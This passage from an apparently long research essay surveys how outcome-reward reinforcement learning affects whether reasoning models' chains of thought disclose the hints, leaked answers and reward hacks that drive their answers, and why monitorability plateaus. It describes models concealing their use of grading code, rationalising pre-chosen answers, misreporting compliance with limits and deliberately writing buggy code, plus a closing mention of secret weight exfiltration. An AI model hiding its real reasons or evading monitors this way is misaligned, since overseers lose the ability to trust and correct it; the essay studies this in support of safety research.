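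The 59% figure applies to one cue. Chua and Evans suggest that models may treat some influences as more acceptable to mention than others. Citing a professor, for example, sounds better than admitting to giving in when the user pushed back.

The comparison is fairly careful. The judge model accepted a response only if it indicated that the cue changed the model's choice, not if it merely mentioned the cue. Reasoning models also write chains of thought two to five times as long, so they might mention cues more often only because they mention more of everything. To check this, Chua and Evans used a score that also penalises false alarms, and the reasoning models still scored much higher.

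It is harder to say how much of the lead comes from outcome rewards. To test whether RLHF discourages openness, Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to stand in for its reward model and rate pairs of responses that gave the same answer, where only one acknowledged the cue. Excluding ties, it preferred the response that did not acknowledge the cue in 63% to 71% of pairs, depending on which model had written them. A program that checks only the answer would have scored both responses equally. Ordinary models may therefore be less open because of their training, and reasoning models may have avoided some of that effect without outcome rewards teaching them to disclose cues. The drop after DPO in the LessWrong experiment fits this explanation.

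A good part of this openness seems to be a way of writing that one model can learn from another's text. Llama-70B almost never described the professor's influence, but a distilled version, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's writing, did so 48% of the time without going through reinforcement learning for reasoning itself. The distilled model was less open about the black-square cue, describing its influence 9% of the time, compared with 25% for DeepSeek-R1.

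The same caution applies to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), which gives the strongest numbers in favour of reinforcement learning. It measures how often a model's written steps are necessary to its answer. On mathematics, the steps were necessary 9% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 88% for o4-mini, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason. Among DeepSeek's models, the rate was 4% for V3.2 and 91% for R1-32B. But R1-32B appears to be one of the distilled models, so its high score may come from imitating another model's reasoning. The pattern did not hold for Grok and Gemini models. Even when a model depends on its written steps, it may still leave out why it took them.

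### Twelve models, all trained with reinforcement learning

In *Lie to Me*, Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. Faithfulness, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

Developers had used reinforcement learning on all 12 models, so the study can't show how much it added. Other factors matter a lot, because the highest and lowest scorers are 50 points apart even though the paper lists reinforcement learning as the training method for both. Model size, measured by the number of parameters used for each token, accounted for only about 7% of the variation. Newer models did better in two families. DeepSeek went from 74.8% with R1 to 89.9% with V3.2-Speciale, and Qwen from 56.3% with QwQ-32B to 68.3% with Qwen3.5-27B. Young takes this as a sign that better training improves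 faithfulness. That may be right, but the developers changed too much between versions to tell which part of the training was responsible.

The kind of hint affected faithfulness about as much as the model did. Across all models, faithfulness was 35.5% when the prompt claimed that the model had given the same answer before, 53.9% when it gave a professor's opinion, 77.7% when it included information about the grading system, and 79.4% when it included an answer from unauthorised access. Models were thus more open about hints that involved breaking rules than about social pressure, so their reasoning is somewhat more useful for detecting cheating than for detecting flattery.

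The models were open mostly in their chain of thought, so someone who reads only the final answer sees little of that openness. A rough keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Why the rates don't line up

Chen's team measured DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness at 39%, Chua and Evans measured it at 59%, and *Lie to Me* reports 74.8%. These scores don't show that the model became more honest over time.

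For one thing, the studies used different mixtures of hints. The 59% figure covers only the professor hint, while the 74.8% figure combines several hints and gives more weight to those that changed more answers. In *Lie to Me*, the two rule-breaking hints produced 59% of all influenced answers, and models acknowledged them most readily. Weighting the five text hints equally would lower the average for all 12 models from 69.7% to about 63%, without any change in what the models wrote.

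The hints were also worded differently. Chen's team revealed the expected answer in a snippet of Python code, while *Lie to Me* stated in plain English that the grading system would look for a particular letter. Its hint about unauthorised access included an instruction to use the information. Models probably find more explicit hints easier to notice and mention.

The text being examined may also differ in kind between models. Li and colleagues point out that some developers release a summary instead of the raw chain of thought. A summary can leave out hesitation and backtracking, or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was, so a low score might reflect the summary more than the model.

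Scores also depend on the judge. Chua and Evans found that changing the judge's instructions moved all their models' scores by similar amounts, which would leave comparisons within a study intact. But in Young's larger set of models, switching from the panel to Claude Sonnet 4 lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by 31 points and raised OLMo-3.1-32B's by 9. A lead of 10 or 20 points between two models may therefore depend on the choice of judge. That choice is much less likely to explain the gap between 59% and 7% in Chua and Evans's study.

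## Does rewarding right answers pay for honest explanation?

An outcome reward encourages honest explanation only if honest attempts are right more often than other attempts. For example, suppose that during GRPO training a model attempts one multiple-choice question four times, and the prompt happens to include grading code that gives the answer as B.

| What the model writes | Answer | Reward | GRPO score |
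|---|---|---|---|
| Works the problem out | B | 1 | +0.58 |
| Says that the grading code gives B | B | 1 | +0.58 |
| Takes B from the code, then writes a derivation to fit it | B | 1 | +0.58 |
| Ignores the code and makes an algebra slip | C | 0 | −1.73 |

The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt scores 0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about +0.58, and the wrong one scores −0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about −1.73. The attempt that admits to using the code and the one that hides it get the same score, so training reinforces them equally.

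They won't necessarily end up equally common, though. If the model hides the code in nine of every ten attempts that use it, nine of every ten updates that reinforce using the code also reinforce hiding it. Training can then make a model cheat more without making it any more open about cheating. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* reports a matching result from Chen's team, in which outcome rewards made a model exploit a misleading signal more often but did not make it more likely to mention the signal. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) also finds that standard reinforcement learning can raise the reward while models still under-report their shortcuts.

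In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful chains of thought, putting the chances at "not very high".

### When honesty affects the score

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, derive a more hopeful result from the same algorithm. They divide attempts by whether the reasoning is correct. Let p be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance that such an attempt reaches the right answer, and β the chance that any other attempt does. If the model makes many attempts at each question, the average GRPO score of an attempt with correct reasoning approaches

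(1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The other attempts average −p(α − β) ÷ σ. Correct reasoning usually leads to right answers more often than incorrect reasoning does, so α is larger than β and training favours correct reasoning, even though nobody grades it.

The derivation works for any property of the text. Wen's team substitute "long" for "correct" to explain why reasoning grows longer during training, and the same substitution works for "honest". Suppose 40% of attempts are honest about a cue. If honest and dishonest attempts are each right 75% of the time, both have an average advantage of 0 and the reward favours neither. If honest attempts are right 90% of the time and dishonest ones 65%, the average advantage is +0.35 for honest attempts and −0.23 for dishonest ones.

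Honesty can also lower the reward. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a LessWrong post, discusses a model that learns to approve or reject loan applications by a hidden rule. If the rule is to approve applicants with a positive net income, attempts that discuss income will usually reach the rewarded decision, so training should make the model discuss it more. But if the rule is to approve applicants with a negative net income, a model that discusses income will usually argue for the wrong decision, so attempts that don't mention it do better. The model can then learn the rule without writing it down. In the experiments the post draws on, training made the model mention the deciding factor more under some rules and less under others.

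Even correct reasoning, which the formula favours, can spread slowly. Wen's team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and had another model check the reasoning behind its right answers. The share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from the start of training. After 180 steps, the model was getting almost all of the easier questions right, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. These flaws can survive because training on questions that the model always gets right no longer changes it.

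### When the model needs to write the steps

Outcome rewards best encourage honest explanation when the model can't do the task without writing out its steps. If it can multiply two long numbers only by writing out the partial products, attempts that include them will be right far more often. α is then well above β, so training favours text that contains the steps.

In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding only correct final answers brought back written reasoning they had switched off. They used Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a long chain of thought, and trained them with GRPO on hard mathematics problems in the mode without one. In the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, accuracy on AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, and the average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. Words and phrases that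 signal checking, such as "wait", rose from 1.3 to 13 per response. Among attempts at the same question, the ones GRPO favoured also looked more like the model's own thinking.

However, the model scored 74% with thinking switched on before any of this training, so the reward seems mostly to have revived a skill it already had. The experiment shows that an outcome reward can favour written steps on hard problems, but not that it can teach a model to write steps if it never does so already.

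A model depends more on its reasoning steps when the task is harder. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly and put an error into one step of its reasoning. They then deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a collection of hard reasoning tasks. On multistep arithmetic, one of the hard tasks, changing a number or an operation led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time.

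The 40.9% is probably too high. Two people checked a random sample and put the rate on the hard tasks at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. They also found lower rates on the easier sets, 15% on MMLU and 0% on grade-school mathematics, so the ranking of the task sets did not change.

The argument from necessity therefore works best near the limit of what a model can do, and even there it applies only to the steps the model needs. A model may have to write partial products to multiply, but it doesn't have to write that it took an answer from the grading code. A leaked answer also makes a hard question easy, so the model no longer needs to write any steps. Cheating that takes planning, such as rewriting a set of tests so that bad code passes, is more likely to show up in the written reasoning.

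### Forty tasks, with and without reasoning

The main experiment by Yu and colleagues bears on both arguments. They chose 40 kinds of puzzle that Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with no previous RLVR training, could solve some of the time. The puzzles came from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically graded tasks that includes ciphers, small sudokus, geometry and matrix operations. For each task, they trained the model on 20,000 examples, with eight attempts per question and up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. Before and after training, they measured CIR (how much the answer depends on the reasoning) and SR (whether a reader can get the answer from the reasoning alone).

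CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, meaning the model had largely settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. Since each measure fell on nearly half the tasks, a rise in accuracy is a poor guide to how the reasoning changed, but these counts don't show that outcome rewards generally make reasoning worse.

Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of tasks with smaller gains. Gains in SR correlated with gains in accuracy (0.57), but the correlation for CIR was not significant (0.17). But both scores also rose on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, where the same training method raised accuracy by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

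To find out whether the reasoning was helping, Yu's team trained a second set of models in the same way, except that these had to answer immediately. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the models that reasoned were on average 5 points less accurate than those that didn't. On the other tasks, they were 18 points more accurate. This is what we would expect from the two arguments together. Training tended to keep useful text where writing helped, but the reward did not encourage it where the model could learn the task without writing.

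*Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) cites similar evidence from classification tasks, where reinforcement learning without explicit thinking can work better than reinforcement learning with it, especially in smaller models.

But the control shows only that the reasoning this model learned to write didn't help on the low-scoring tasks. After Yu's team fine-tuned the model on up to 512 worked examples from a stronger model, its final accuracy on eight of these tasks rose from about 30% to as much as 63%. Written steps could apparently have raised the reward, but the model rarely wrote useful ones, and GRPO can only reinforce text that a model already produces some of the time. Consistent with this, tasks that started with higher CIR or SR also tended to end with higher scores (correlations of 0.40 and 0.62).

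Two of the tasks illustrate the difference. In one geometry problem, the model must find the point where a triangle's three altitudes meet. After training, it tended to write out slopes and line equations, then compute where the lines crossed. A reader can check each of these steps, and the answer depends on them. In a matrix task, the model must apply a list of operations to a small grid of numbers. Here accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a plan. One chain of thought lists the operations, such as removing the third column and replacing every 8 with a 6, but never shows a resulting grid. The answer takes several tokens to write, so the model may do some of the computation while writing it.

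In an appendix, Yu's team describe a run on the same geometry task in which both scores fell and the reasoning ended up as little more than "Use the formula for the orthocenter of a triangle". The appendix attributes this run to Qwen2.5-3B, which contradicts the main results, but the label is probably a mistake because the passage is about other models.

Reasoning can also become more detailed without becoming correct. The paper's example from MATH asks for the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|. Before training, the model only describes the two boundaries. After training, it calculates intersections, concludes that the region is a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, and gives the area as 4.5. The answer is right, but the region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), which happens to have the same area as the triangle.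 An outcome reward gives this attempt full marks, and a verifier who followed the steps would also arrive at 4.5.

Three other models gave broadly similar results. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with low scores on most tasks. The 7-billion-parameter version did better on SR, which generally rose during training, but its CIR still ended near zero on some tasks. Training with DrGRPO, a variant of the GRPO algorithm, produced nearly the same uninformative text as GRPO on five tasks.

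### A representation learned for another purpose

Anwar and colleagues explain such mixed results with an idea from transfer learning, which means training a network for one task and reusing what it has learned for another. A network trained to recognise dogs, for example, learns an internal representation of features such as fur and ears. That representation may help with recognising cats, but it could be useless for judging how far away an animal is, because the first task never required information about distance. Anwar's team cite a 2018 comparison of 26 visual tasks in which some pairs transferred well and others badly.

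On this view, a chain of thought is also a learned representation, but one made of words. The model learns it to earn rewards, and a monitor later reuses it for a different task. Training has kept only what helped earn the rewards, but people can easily mistake the text for a full account of the model's computation because it is in ordinary language.

Monitorability therefore depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. A chain of thought from a mathematics problem will probably contain intermediate results, because the model uses them, and a monitor can check these for arithmetic errors. But a monitor that checks whether the model recognised the problem from its training data may find nothing, since writing that down would not have improved the answer.

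The view explains successes and failures in the same terms, but predicting which information will survive training still requires finding out whether attempts that contain it are right more often. Anwar's team conclude that developers should train for monitorability directly, and they propose rewarding text that carries more information about the output.

A chain of thought can also become more useful to a reader while the model depends on it less. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Of Chains and Gains*, which studied models that describe an image's quality and then rate it. They measured how well the ratings matched people's rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.60 with its own reasoning and 0.88 with reasoning written by a version trained with RLVR, so training had improved the text.

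The team then gave each model the reasoning for a different image. The untrained model's score fell from 0.60 to 0.05 because it followed the text. The trained model's score fell only from 0.89 to 0.81 because it mostly followed the image. The score of a larger trained model, with 32 billion parameters, fell from 0.82 to 0.39, so that model still relied on the reasoning a good deal. Favoring the image is partly sensible, since a model that can see the image should give little weight to a description of another one. But it also means an overseer could read an accurate description that had little to do with the rating.

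The same study shows how little an outcome reward constrains the way a model reaches its answer. The team added a neutral sentence to each prompt, repeating it eight times for most good images and writing it once for most bad ones. The model learned to use the repetition as a sign of quality. When the team reversed the pairing, the model's score fell from 0.89 to 0.59.

### Vestigial reasoning

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that training often doesn't remove reasoning that a model no longer needs. Its author now thinks that much of a chain of thought can be left over from earlier training, having once assumed that reinforcement learning would make every token useful. The leftover text may even describe the real reason for the answer, although the model no longer uses that text to reach it.

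Written reasoning can survive after the model stops needing it because the reward doesn't penalize it. Early in training, a line of reasoning that appears in successful attempts becomes more probable. Later the model learns to reach the answer directly, but its successful attempts still contain the old text, so training keeps reinforcing both. To test whether the trained loan model still needed its written reasoning, an experimenter made it answer without writing any. It usually made the same decisions.

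In an extreme case from Yu's experiments, the trained Llama 3.2-3B ended up writing only "reasoning process here" on futoshiki, a number puzzle. It had copied the placeholder from its instructions.

Text can also be useless from the start. A model that happens to repeat a word in a successful attempt becomes more likely to do so again. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, 1a3orn (2025) compares this to an athlete who wins while wearing red socks and then wears them to every important game. This may explain some of the odd text in released models. OpenAI's o3 sometimes repeated words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" many times, and *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ often wrote nonsense before giving a clear final answer.

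According to a Meta report on a coding model, quoted in a comment under the post, gibberish usually lowers the reward, so it becomes rarer at first. It can become more common later, when training reinforces successful attempts that happen to contain it.

The strange words might instead be a compact new language, or filler that helps the model break out of a repetitive line of thought. 1a3orn suggests testing this by deleting them. Performance should drop a great deal if they are a working language, and little or not at all if they are leftovers. A small drop would be hard to interpret because, as another commenter points out, the words may help slightly by giving the model more steps of computation, and deleting them leaves it with text unlike anything it saw in training.

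One objection is that a length penalty would remove useless text, since attempts without it score higher if each token slightly reduces the reward. Under GRPO, even a tiny penalty can have a large effect. Suppose all four attempts at a question are right, but one is twice as long as the others, and the penalty reduces the rewards to 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the shorter attempts score +0.58 and the long one −1.73, the same scores as when the fourth attempt was wrong.

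So a length penalty would probably remove much of the leftover text, but it applies equally to text that a reader needs. Anwar's team trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, and a judge model rated its chains of thought from 0 to 4 on how complete and understandable they were. On GPQA Diamond, the average fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 steps of training and to 3.48 after 200. It also fell on AIME, from 3.87 to 3.63, and slightly on a harder version of MMLU. These losses are modest, but they came from only 200 steps.

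A length penalty also depends on the reasoning text, so it is no longer a pure outcome reward. It could push a model towards dense shorthand, although shorter text would also leave less room for hidden messages. If a model can already answer without writing out its reasoning, it minimizes the penalty by writing none. An overseer would then lose even the leftover text, which is an unreliable guide to how the model works now but may still record what it once took into account.

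## Why do the gains level off?

In most of the Harvard runs, monitorability rose for a few hundred steps and then stalled while accuracy kept improving, so training was still changing the model but no longer in a way that helped a monitor. The plateau could come from less varied responses, more attention to the prompt, hard questions, long responses, poor reasoning at the start, or a reward that never depended on disclosure. Several of these could be true at once. Any explanation has to account for the timing, since a factor that stays constant can keep scores low without making a rising curve flatten.

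### Narrowing

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about its next token. It is 1 bit if two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, but about 0.08 bits if the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. RLVR usually lowers the average entropy, so a model's attempts at the same question become more alike.

*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens under GRPO. Reinforcing an already likely success concentrates the probabilities further, while discouraging a likely failure spreads them out. When the team trained Qwen3-4B, the model was more confident in its successful attempts, and reinforcing them had the larger effect even though GRPO's scores average zero. The successful patterns then turned up more often, and training reinforced them again.

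*Monitorability as a Free Gift* suggests that monitorability rises partly because the model narrows to a few patterns of reasoning that are easy to monitor. If so, the gain should end when entropy has little further to fall. Across copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model saved during training, entropy and g-mean² had a correlation of about −0.82 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The correlation was also clearly negative on GPQA, but weaker or less consistent on other tests.

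The effect of the training data also fits this explanation. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that entropy fell further when the training questions were less varied. In the Harvard runs, the most varied mixture had the largest late gain, possibly because the single-subject runs had done most of their narrowing early.

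A correlation with entropy across saved copies of a model is weak evidence that entropy is the cause, because anything else that changes steadily during training will also correlate with entropy. Copies saved a few steps apart are also nearly the same model, so they are not independent data points.

Narrowing also doesn't determine which pattern the model settles on. Suppose the model mentions a hint in 70% of its successful attempts at one question and 30% at another. If it settles on the more common pattern for each question, it will always mention the hint on the first and never on the second, and the average will stay at 50%. Narrowing therefore explains why scores level off better than why they rose. It could also explain why training on science made Qwen3-4B harder to monitor on some tests, if the model settled on leaving the hint out.

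### Attention to the prompt

When a transformer writes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The Harvard team averaged these weights over the whole network and found that more monitorable models attend more to the prompt and less to their own reasoning. The shift towards the prompt appeared both while the models were reasoning and while they were answering.

If models mention more hints only because they read the prompt more closely, the gain is partly a product of the test. It would stop growing once models noticed most hints, and it would largely disappear in tests where the prompt contains no hints to mention.

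The attention pattern has other possible explanations. A longer chain of thought has more tokens to receive attention, so differences in length could produce some of the pattern. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* also found the opposite pattern when it compared two models on hinted GPQA questions. When the hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases, and a 14-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. The paper measured how sensitive each model's answer was to small changes in the internal representation of each token, and found that Qwen3-8B depended less on the prompt and more on its reasoning than the distilled model did.

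In a controlled test, the same paper stopped answer tokens from attending directly to the prompt during training updates, without changing the attempts or their rewards. This and similar changes made the models' shortcuts more visible in their reasoning. The direct route from prompt to answer therefore affects disclosure, but the experiment doesn't show that this route causes the plateau.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested what happens when the prompt contains no cue. They trained pairs of models from the same starting point on the same prompts. One model in each pair earned rewards for doing the task properly and the other for doing something else:

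- exceeding a word limit instead of keeping to it
- preferring Gemini's response to Claude's when people had rated them equal
- writing code that passed some tests and failed others

The models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the wrongly rewarded ones misbehaved in 87% of attempts on average. The monitor flagged only 18% of that misbehaviour, and the average g-mean² was 0.13. Models wrote up to three times the word limit while they wrote about staying within it in their chains of thought. On the Gemini task, no model scored above 0.04.

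These scores aren't directly comparable with the Harvard ones because the models, tasks and monitors all differ. But they support the suspicion that hint tests partly measure how likely a model is to discuss its prompt.

The formula for g-mean² can also inflate a gain. In the earlier example, a model gives the hinted answer in 80% of attempts with the cue and 20% without it, and a monitor that flags 60% of the hinted answers gets a corrected detection rate of 0.8. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this rate is only an upper limit on the share of cue-caused answers that the monitor catches. It assumes that as many of the flags as possible fell on cue-caused answers. If as many as possible fell on the other answers instead, the monitor caught only 47% of the cue-caused ones.

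Now suppose training makes the model resist hints, so that it gives the hinted answer in 40% of attempts with the cue. The monitor still flags 60% of those answers, and nothing else changes. The lower limit falls from 47% to 20%. The corrected rate rises from 0.8 to its maximum of 1, so the model looks easier to monitor, but only because it follows fewer hints.

In one test by Fu and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B's score on logic questions with answer cues rose by 12 points after training when they used the upper limit, but fell by 6 when they used the lower one. The Harvard scores use the upper limit, so some of their gain could also come from that choice.

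### Difficulty and response length

The Harvard team also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems of different difficulty, for 400 steps each. Easy problems had 8 to 16 right answers in 16 attempts, hard problems had 1 to 8, and the medium set mixed the two. In separate runs on the medium set, the team raised the maximum response length during training. The table shows the resulting g-mean² on each kind of test.

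| Training problems | Maximum response (tokens) | Mathematics | Code | Science | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4,096 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Medium | 4,096 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Hard | 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Medium | 6,144 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Medium | 8,192 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The gains could level off when mostly hard problems are left to learn from. As a model improves, it starts to solve the easy problems every time, and they then provide no learning signal under GRPO. Late training would increasingly resemble training on hard problems alone, which brought almost no gain.

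*Monitorability as a Free Gift* suggests that the model rarely solved the hard problems, so training had few successes to reinforce and caused little narrowing. This model was also much less accurate than the others. However, a problem with 1 to 8 right answers in 16 attempts should still give GRPO successes and failures to compare. The explanation holds only if the problems were harder for this model than their labels suggest, perhaps because the token limit cut off its longer solutions. Since difficulty changed accuracy and narrowing together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

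Harder test questions also lowered monitorability. Scores were lower on larger logic puzzles than on smaller ones, and on GPQA than on easier science questions from MMLU. This can't explain the plateau, because the test questions stayed the same throughout training. If anything, they became easier for the model as it improved, which should have kept raising its monitorability.

The result seems to conflict with evidence that models use their reasoning more on hard questions. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared how early a model's answer could be detected in its internal activations with how early it appeared in the text. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU but 0.012 on GPQA Diamond, where the text tracked the model's confidence as it grew. Jia and Mu planted errors in a model's reasoning and found that more of these errors led to wrong answers when the tasks were harder.

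When a model has low confidence in an answer, a wrong reasoning step or a hint may change that answer more easily. Within MMLU, planted errors changed the answer 7.5% of the time on high-school psychology and 53.7% on global facts, which mostly tests recall. The model probably followed the errors on global facts because it lacked the relevant knowledge, rather than because the questions needed many steps. Hard questions could therefore make answers depend more on both the written reasoning and hints, without making the model more likely to mention the hints.

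Raising the limit on response length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the average score from 0.36 to 0.29, even though accuracy improved slightly. The Harvard team suggests that longer responses allow rambling or repetitive reasoning that is harder to monitor. That is plausible, but they tested the higher limit on only one small model with one set of problems. Length would explain the plateau only if responses kept getting longer during the main runs, which all had the 4,096-token limit.

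Longer reasoning isn't always worse. When Yu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a set of tasks, the tasks with longer chains of thought had higher CIR (correlation 0.7) and SR (0.59). The shortest chains were almost empty, so extra length often added missing steps. A response of several thousand tokens already has room for those steps.

Making the reasoning longer also does little by itself to help a monitor catch cheating. Anwar and colleagues took a coding model that hid its cheating and rewarded it for every token of reasoning. Its chains of thought grew from 53 tokens to 233 on average, but the monitor's detection rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.9%.

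### Starting point

GRPO can reinforce only what a model already sometimes writes, so the same reward should lead to different plateaus from different starting points.

Yu and colleagues found correlations between initial and final scores of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR, which fit this prediction. Squaring these figures suggests that the starting score accounts for about 16% of the variation in the final ranking for CIR and 38% for SR. Some tasks may also suit written reasoning better, which would raise both the initial and the final scores.

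The team's fine-tuning experiment is a better test because it directly changed the model's starting point. Before the usual reinforcement learning, the team trained the model on the reasoning, but not the final answers, from worked solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. The experiment raised accuracy on eight low-scoring tasks.

| Worked solutions | Final CIR (approximate) | Final SR (approximate) |
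|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Both scores fell during reinforcement learning without the worked solutions, but rose under the same reward with even a few of them. An outcome reward could therefore do better than a low plateau on these tasks.

This is the best controlled evidence for any of the explanations, but it covers only eight puzzles and small models. It also concerns whether the text contains useful steps, not whether the model admits to using a hint. A different starting point changes the final scores but doesn't by itself explain why the Harvard curves flattened when they did.

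### Missing incentive

Early in training, an outcome reward may raise both accuracy and monitorability because it rewards writing out useful steps. Once the model writes out the steps it needs, mentioning a hint earns no extra reward, so monitorability stalls while accuracy can keep rising. If that is right, a new incentive should make monitorability rise again.

Yan and Hewitt came close to testing this without rewarding the reasoning text. They had a language model examine the outputs and rewards from a first training run and describe what the reward favoured. In a second run, they added this description to some of the prompts while the model made its attempts, then trained the model to produce the successful attempts without the description.

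In early experiments, every prompt included the description. Nearly every chain of thought then mentioned it, whether the attempt was good or bad, so the reward didn't favour mentioning it. To fix this, later experiments included the description in only half of the attempts at each question. Attempts that mentioned the real goal could then score better than those that didn't, and training could reinforce mentioning it.

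Average g-mean² rose from 0.13 to 0.37, and the monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%. One model's reasoning now included "We need to produce buggy solution". The monitor also raised more false alarms about properly trained models, especially on the Gemini task. The result fits the missing-incentive explanation, but it also fits the prompt and starting-point explanations, because the description gave the models something to discuss and made them discuss it from the start.

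Other researchers have changed the training objective. Yu and colleagues raised CIR and SR by adding either one to the outcome reward, with little change in accuracy. Anwar and colleagues made reasoning more monitorable with an objective that favours text carrying information about the output, even in models whose reasoning no one had deliberately degraded.

These successes show that the models could have done better, but not that the lack of such a reward caused the plateau. A strong enough reward might raise monitorability regardless of what had stopped it from rising before. However, Anwar and colleagues cite earlier work in which directly rewarding a monitor's accuracy brought only limited and inconsistent gains. They suggest that a yes-or-no reward gives the model little guidance on how to change its text.

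### Comparing the explanations

| Explanation | Kind of evidence | Size of models (parameters) | Could it explain the timing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | Correlation | 1.5 and 4 billion | Yes, if gains end when entropy stops falling |
| Attention to the prompt | Correlation, plus controlled runs that block the direct route to the answer | 1 to 12 billion | Yes, if the model comes to notice most hints |
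| Hard training problems | Controlled runs on one set of problems | 1.5 billion | Yes, if the easy problems run out |
| Longer responses | Controlled runs on one set of problems | 1.5 billion | Only if responses keep growing |
| Starting point | Correlation, plus controlled runs on eight tasks | Mostly 3 billion | No, but it helps explain the level |
| Missing incentive | Controlled runs that add an incentive | 1.5 to 120 billion | Yes, once the useful steps are in place |

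Several of these explanations most likely apply together. The model's starting habits and the missing incentive probably limit how high monitorability can go, and narrowing may determine how soon it reaches that limit. Some of the early gain probably comes from the hint test itself. The role of narrowing is the least certain because none of these studies changed entropy and measured the effect on monitorability.

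### Separating narrowing from missing incentive

Researchers already have the tools for such an experiment. Li and colleagues control entropy without changing the reward, by choosing which attempts the model learns from. Their method leaves out attempts with positive scores when entropy is too low and those with negative scores when it is too high. Jin and colleagues instead add a bonus for entropy whenever it falls below a target. With entropy held near its starting level, their 7-billion-parameter model kept improving on AIME 2024 and overtook the version trained without the bonus. A model can therefore learn from an outcome reward without losing much entropy overall.

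Training can also narrow a model without rewarding right answers. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewarded models only for low entropy, and their accuracy rose on mathematics and science questions. Such training would have to be short or use a steadier measure of confidence, because *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) found that it can end with a model repeating one character whatever the prompt.

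Starting from the same model, the experiment would need four kinds of run:

| Training | Expected if narrowing drives the gains | Expected if the missing incentive limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward, entropy free to fall | Early gain, then a plateau | Early gain, then a plateau |
| Outcome reward, entropy held at its starting level | Little or no gain | Much the same gain and plateau |
| Reward for confidence only | Early gain, then a plateau | No dependable gain |
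| Outcome reward until the plateau, then an added reward for disclosure with entropy held steady | No further gain | A new rise |

A further run could spread the fall in entropy over all 800 steps. If narrowing drives the gains, they should last much longer. If accuracy still levels off at about the same value, the missing incentive is the better explanation.

Leaving out successful attempts changes both the model's entropy and what it learns, so the experiment should control entropy in both ways and compare models at equal accuracy. It should also include misbehaviour learned in training, as in Yan and Hewitt's tasks, because a model can't reveal that just by repeating its prompt. For hint tests, researchers should report both of Fu and colleagues' limits and use the same questions throughout. Each run would need several repeats, since the late changes in the Harvard experiment were often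 only a few hundredths of a point.

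## Do more capable models still need to write their reasoning down?

If a model can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, it will fail without them, so training with an outcome reward keeps the steps in the text. Korbak and colleagues expect the most serious harms, such as a model secretly copying its own weights out of a developer's control, to require sophisticated planning, which needs somewhere to store intermediate results.

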